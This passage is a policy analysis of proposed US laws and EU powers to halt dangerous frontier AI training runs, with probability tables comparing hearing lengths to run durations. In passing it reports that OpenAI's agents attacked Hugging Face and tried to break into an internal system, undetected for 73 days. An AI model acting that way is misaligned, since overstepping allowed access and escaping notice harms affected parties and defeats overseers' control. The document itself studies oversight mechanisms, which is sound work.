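This wait is aimed at AI speeding up AI research. It would not by itself delay a public release, prevent theft or stop employees from using the model for other work. Its effect would also depend heavily on how Congress defined "much stronger". If ordinary updates counted, a company could have several waits running at once. If only rare jumps in ability counted, developers might divide one jump into several smaller steps.

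In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals find hard to follow, but much of the burden would also fall on Anthropic, because it is among the companies most likely to train a model strong enough to trigger the wait.

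A licensing law makes the developer wait for permission instead of for a fixed number of days. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published an early model law of this kind, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2024. It would have required permits for frontier AI and given officials emergency powers to stop work that already had a permit. The powers matter because officials decide on a permit using what they know before the run, and the danger in the example appears only halfway through it. Critics considered the powers far too broad, and Congress never adopted the draft.

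Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act revived the idea of licensing in late 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow decision would keep the model off the market, as it does with a new reactor. But the requirement would not apply to training, so the model could still be stolen or misused inside the company while officials considered the application.

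Hashim and colleagues judge a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so an agency could learn of a danger much sooner. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models became more capable, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

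Hashim and colleagues criticise the timing in SAFE. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is long enough for six consecutive 90-day runs. Until evaluators were in place, the Secretary could stop a run quickly but would depend on the developer, or on chance, to find out that it was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has a similar but shorter gap. It delays the rules for licensing verification organisations by up to 180 days but sets no delay for halt orders.

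### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but if a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

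Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives the company the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to reply before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Ten working days is about two weeks, so a Commission that learned of the danger on day 45 and asked for a reply at once could have one by about day 59, well before the run ended. But the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request, and neither article sets a deadline for its decision. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear from it again. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge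 suspends it.

Without a final deadline, the company may get longer to test the evidence, and the Commission does not lose its case because an official is a day late, as the Commerce Secretary might under the FRONTIER Act. But a company whose model is already on sale could use the dialogue to delay withdrawing it, and a company subject to an urgent measure can rely only on the word "promptly".

The Act is also poorly suited to stopping a training run. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the strongest measures in Article 93 concern the model's availability there. However, the Act can give the Commission early notice. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes is met at 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so this notice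 may come before training ends. The Commission could then prepare its questions and be ready to act when the model reached the European market.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the American bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since its referral on July 23. King notes that the science committee also has a claim to the bill. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, pressed in August for a September committee session to amend the bill and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached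 the House floor by September 17.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act so that, unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan were still talking. The 45-day calendar comes from the July text, and negotiators could still change it.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet formally introduced. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline on November 19 in a press release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE is the only one of the three newest proposals with support from both parties. The Kill Switch Act also has a sponsor from each party, but it has not become law either.

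In September, Senate negotiators were working on another approach, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a general duty would be easier to challenge under the *Intuit* ruling than a specific test threshold.

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. They could keep the July deadlines, but they could also correct the two faults that matter most for a training run, which are that the first hearing has no time limit and that a halt ends automatically if the Secretary decides late.

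## Calculating whether a hearing could end in time

Suppose a warning about a dangerous model is equally likely to reach an agency on any day of a 90-day training run. A 40-day hearing that starts the same day has a 56% chance of ending before training does, and a 366-day hearing has no chance. This simple model is an original illustration, not a published estimate.

The timing condition compared the length of the procedure with *L*, the time left before the harm. If a run lasts *R* days and the warning comes on day *t*, the time left in training is *R* − *t*. A hearing of *H* days ends in time only if it starts by day *R* − *H*, and the chance of that is:

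1 − *H*/*R*

If *H* is longer than *R*, the chance is zero.

| Length of hearing | 90-day run | 270-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 92% | 97% |
| 40 days | 56% | 85% |
| 366 days | 0% | 0% |

The largest runs of known length took about 90 days, and Epoch AI thinks runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, or roughly 270 days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would get an answer to its objection within 7 days of a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act would allow 40 days from the order to the decision. The DEA's cases averaged 366 days in 2012.

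Under both bills, the company has to stop before the procedure starts. The table shows what would happen if Congress put the same procedures before the halt. They would probably take longer that way, because a company that is still training gains from delay. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the company could use up 10 of the 40 days by waiting until the last moment to ask for a hearing.

### When the agency learns late

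The first table assumes that the agency learns of the danger at once and that the developer stops immediately. If detecting the danger takes *D* days and complying takes *C* days, the chance falls to 1 − (*D* + *H* + *C*)/*R*. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 suggest two values for *D*. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, but 73 days after one of its agents first tried to break into an internal system. The next table uses both values and allows one day to comply.

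| Time to decide | 90-day run, 4 days to detect | 90-day run, 73 days to detect | 270-day run, 4 days to detect | 270-day run, 73 days to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 17% | 98% | 72% |
| 7 days | 87% | 10% | 96% | 70% |
| 40 days | 50% | 0% | 83% | 58% |
| 366 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If detection takes 73 days, even an order issued within a day would usually come too late for a 90-day run. Cutting detection from 73 days to 4 saves 69 days, about twice the 33 days saved by cutting a hearing from 40 days to 7.

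Reporting deadlines help less than they appear to. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting only when they have good reason to believe one occurred. The rule would not have shortened the 73 days during which OpenAI had not yet connected the events, but it would have prevented a further delay like the one in the Australian Medicare case.

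One day is a reasonable allowance for stopping a training run on a single company's chips, but stopping AI agents already at work may take longer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, often controlled by different companies. Even if the developer stops the model, another system may still carry out instructions the model has already sent.

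Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the obstacle for agentic systems was usually a lack of technical means, not of legal authority. These incidents mainly involve systems in use, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a developer could pause training. But they suggest an order against internal use could take much longer to carry out than an order against further training.

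### Which deadline the hearing has to meet

The relevant deadline may be the day harm becomes possible rather than the end of training. If that is day *M*, the chance of finishing in time is (*M* − *H*)/*R*, limited to between 0 and 100%. The table applies this formula to the 90-day run, again assuming instant detection and compliance.

| Deadline | 7-day hearing | 40-day hearing | 366-day hearing |
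|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use starts on day 60 | 59% | 22% | 0% |
| Training ends on day 90 | 92% | 56% | 0% |
| Release on day 120 | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Release on day 150 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Release on day 300 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A 40-day hearing is a poor safeguard against dangerous internal use, because the warning would have to come in the first 20 days, but it is a good one against public misuse if the developer waits a month or two before release. The last row roughly matches the seven months OpenAI waited before releasing GPT-4, but even that wait would be too short for a 366-day hearing. To be sure of finishing a hearing that long before release, the developer would have to wait a full year after training.

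The percentages are the same for hosted release and publication of weights if they happen on the same day. With release on day 120, a 40-day hearing is late only if the warning comes after day 80, and then by no more than 10 days. A late hearing may still be worth finishing for a hosted model, because the agency can then cut off access, but once weights are published, it can do little except prevent further releases.

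The order an agency needs also changes once the deadline passes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that once dangerous systems exist, controls on training matter less and governments have to restrict how people run them. If the agency in the example asked on day 45 for an order against further training and won on day 95, it would by then need a different order, and possibly new evidence.

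Someone could steal the weights on any day, so the risk of theft grows with the length of the hearing. If the chance of theft is 0.1% a day, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of a theft during the hearing is 0.7% over 7 days, 3.9% over 40 days and 31% over 366 days. An order that only stopped training would not remove this risk.

### Why warnings may come late

A model can't pose a new danger until it surpasses every earlier model in the relevant skill. Developers run many of their tests near the end of a run, and some dangerous skills may emerge only in post-training. So a warning is probably more likely to come on day 80 than on day 10.

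If the likelihood of a warning rises in proportion to the number of days trained, the chance that the hearing finishes in time becomes (1 − *H*/*R*)². For a 90-day run, the chance falls from 92% to 85% with a 7-day hearing, and from 56% to 31% with a 40-day hearing. For a 270-day run, it falls to 95% and 73% for the same two hearings.

A sharper threshold lowers the odds more. If the danger can appear only in the last 30 days of a 90-day run, a 7-day hearing still has a 77% chance of ending in time, but a 40-day hearing has none. Longer runs do not solve this problem. If the danger can appear only in the last third of a 270-day run, the odds are the same as those for a 90-day run in the first table.

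The timing of warnings also depends on when people look for them, since a model may already have much of its general ability halfway through training. Nobody has published enough dated warnings from frontier runs to show which pattern is more common.

### Six ways to improve the odds

The next table starts from a 40-day hearing before a halt and assumes that a warning is equally likely on any day of a 90-day run. The 10-day savings from the panel and the advance evidence are also assumptions, because no agency has tried either with a frontier model.

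| Change | Days gained | Chance of deciding in time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | Nearly half of all decisions come too late |
| Approval before the run starts | 40 | 100%, but only for dangers that officials can foresee | Every run starts 40 days late |
| A test on day 50, if the first would otherwise come on day 90 | 40 | 56% instead of 0% | Testing every run |
| Standstill during the hearing | 40 | 100% | The developer loses 40 days even if it wins |
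| Standing technical panel | 10 | 67% | Paying experts between cases |
| Written evidence filed in advance | 10 | 67% | Paperwork for runs that nobody disputes |
| Order within a day, hearing afterwards | 39 | 99% | A mistaken order costs up to 40 days |

Mark and Scher compare approval before a training run with the rules for new drugs, under which the developer deals with regulators at each stage, and with nuclear plants, which need one licence to build and another to operate. An AI law could likewise require one approval before training and another before release. Approval before training would protect the public while the hearing lasted, but at its recent pace OpenAI would miss about seven releases during a 366-day wait. Even with approval, the agency in the example would need a quick way to act on day 45.

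The approval tests themselves could soon be out of date, and updating them by rule could be slow. According to Mark and Scher, a major new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open to public comment and up to 90 more in a second review. Those steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule, which is long enough for two 90-day training runs in a row. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read the exception narrowly, and one struck down a federal mask mandate partly because the agency had misused the exception. Mark and Scher therefore urge Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps.

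**Tests during training.** The best date for a single test is day *R* − *H*, which is day 50 for a 40-day hearing in a 90-day run. A full hearing on any danger that has appeared by then can still finish before training ends. Earlier tests would not improve the odds of meeting that deadline, and a danger that appears later needs some other remedy. If employees will start using the model on day 60, the best test date is day 20.

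Testing on fixed dates can work badly. With tests on days 30 and 60, the chance of finishing a 40-day hearing in time is only 33%, because a danger that appears on day 31 goes unnoticed until day 60, which is too late to finish the hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require outside reports every six months and summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months, but even the three-month schedule is too slow.

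Engineers can test a saved copy while training continues, so a test need not delay the run. A stricter rule would make them wait for the result before continuing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build highly capable AI, recommends thresholds at which work must stop until effective safeguards are in place. It would also require technical teams to submit a written safety case to the project's board before training resumed. A private company's board has a financial interest in approving the case, so an outside body would have to judge it.

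**A standstill** is the simplest way to make a slow hearing safe, and how much it delays the developer depends on what has to wait. A warning on day 45 leads to a decision by day 85. If the developer may keep training but not release the model, a release planned for day 120 would not be delayed. If training has to stop as well, the developer loses all 40 days. A standstill on release alone would be the better choice for preventing public misuse, but it would not prevent theft or dangerous internal use.

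If a developer has to halt a run because an official has accused it of something, it loses the use of its property just as it would under an order. Due process therefore entitles it to a prompt hearing, even if the legislature calls the halt a standstill. A waiting period for every large run, like the one for mergers, would be easier to defend because it doesn't depend on an accusation.

A standing panel and advance evidence would work best together. If the 10 days each saves add up, a 40-day hearing would take 20 days and have a 78% chance of finishing in time. The panel would already know the developer's tests, and the developer would have filed its security plan and training records before the dispute began.

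Some of this evidence might soon exist anyway. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. But public reports would leave out the details a panel most needs, and a confidential file containing those details would attract thieves. Panels would also be short of people to serve on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of an OpenAI proposal, found that most of what such a system would need has yet to be built, including the institutions that would assess the models.

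Perez recommends starting with a temporary halt order when AI agents threaten serious and imminent harm. The order would state its reasons, explain what the company had to do to resume, and end after a short period unless officials showed a fresh need for it. The company would also get a prompt review. Perez regards the AI Kill Switch Act's 7-day procedure as close to the review he wants, but he criticises the bill for setting no time limit on the order. He is writing about systems already in operation, but the same approach would suit a training run, where an early halt is usually easier to reverse.

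### Whether to act before the hearing

Issuing a short order before the hearing prevents more harm than holding the hearing first, but it also stops some developers by mistake. A rough comparison of the two approaches requires three more quantities: the share of warnings that are correct (*p*), the cost to the developer of each lost day (*c*) and the expected harm if a dangerous model is not stopped in time (*V*).

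If the hearing comes first, a correct warning leads to harm with probability *H*/*R*. If the order comes first, a false warning costs the developer *H* days. Acting first is better when:

*p* × *V* × *H*/*R* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *H*

*H* appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving:

*V* > *c* × *R* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For a 90-day run, if only one warning in ten is correct, the expected harm must be worth more than 810 days of delay to justify acting before a hearing. If a lost day costs $10 million, that is $8.1 billion. If half the warnings are correct, the figure drops to $900 million, slightly less than the $1 billion in property damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. Better tests would therefore do more to justify acting first than a modest change in the hearing's length.

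This result holds only if the hearing is shorter than the run. A 366-day hearing would always end too late if the agency had to wait for it before acting, but if the agency acted first, every false warning would delay the developer by a year. With one warning in ten correct, the expected harm would have to exceed about $33 billion to justify that delay, so an agency that acts first still needs a short hearing. The comparison leaves out wrong decisions at the hearing and the public's loss when a useful model is delayed. Many people would also object to putting a price on deaths.

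### Haste and repeated renewals

An agency that acts within a day can easily go too far. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it. As Perez recounts, the judge objected that officials had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. An AI agency would invite the same objection if it halted several companies' training runs because one model had failed a test.

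The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring each order to name the models it covers and describe the activity that creates the risk. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must also apply any relevant published test methods. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without applying them, which saves time but makes the early decision more prone to error.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that a government can act more hastily when it has no settled procedure. If an AI system caused a serious cyberattack, they expect that a White House under intense political pressure would improvise a response and probably overreach. They were defending a voluntary review of new models, but their reasoning also supports writing the rules for emergency orders in advance.

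Waiting for certainty can also be a mistake. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, days after the plane's second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. The world's other main aviation regulators had already done so. The comparison is limited because the FAA had evidence from two crashes, while an AI agency might have one disputed test.

The same grounding lasted 616 days. The FAA lifted it on November 18, 2020, and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. Few people would now say it should have ended sooner, but an emergency halt of that length would outlast six consecutive 90-day training runs.

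In the drilling case, the Interior Department withdrew the order the court had blocked and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order. Perez notes that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A developer could face the same problem if an agency replaced each expired order with a new one.

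The FRONTIER Act's restriction on repeated provisional orders would make that tactic harder. But the bill sets no limit on how many times the Secretary can renew a final order. A first order and three renewals would last 360 days, about as long as the DEA's average case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests making long pauses harder by requiring approval from increasingly senior people as a pause continues. An AI law could do something similar by letting the Secretary renew an order once and requiring a court to approve any further renewal.

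### Abuse of the power

The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. Frazier and Rozenshtein also worry that officials could favour some companies if they choose which ones get early access to new models and use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify.

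A hearing before every halt would make such abuse harder, but it would protect a developer whose model really was dangerous. The Center for American Progress instead accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models, and wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Early court review would be more useful than an override, which would be slow because Congress would normally need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

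Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send each order to several congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with some information removed. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might know nothing about a halt for up to 45 days. Publishing the company's name and a short reason within a day or two would make it harder to use the power for favouritism, and the Secretary could still withhold dangerous technical details.

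### Lost lead time and rivals abroad

Supporters of a quick halt can argue that the developer loses little, because it can resume training from a saved copy. The main weakness of that argument is that a halt can put the developer behind its competitors. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede a similar problem with a 90-day review before release, which is that a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't.

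If the field kept its recent pace, it would advance about 1.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index during a mistaken 40-day halt and about 0.3 points during a 7-day halt. A developer could probably make up the 0.3 points. It could use its idle chips for other work, unless the order covered that too. After a mistaken order, the government could compensate the developer for the chips but could not restore a lost lead.

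The same objection applies between countries. A halt order would stop a company in the United States, but a Chinese company could carry on with a similar run. In May, President Trump postponed the executive order on reviews because, he said, he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

The argument about China is much stronger against long proceedings before training than against a short order aimed at one model. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out about seven months after the first hosted model at its level. A single 40-day halt would use up less than a fifth of that gap, and it would affect only one of several leading American companies. If every run required an approval process that took 366 days, the delay would be longer than the entire gap.

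It is also stronger if the danger is the same whoever builds the model. If a Chinese developer would publish equally dangerous weights two months later, an American halt might only delay the harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with verification because neither side trusts the other. No such agreement exists, and negotiating one would take far longer than any run in these tables. Until there is one, a halt order could still allow a few weeks to fix the model, improve security or prepare defences against attacks the model would make easier.
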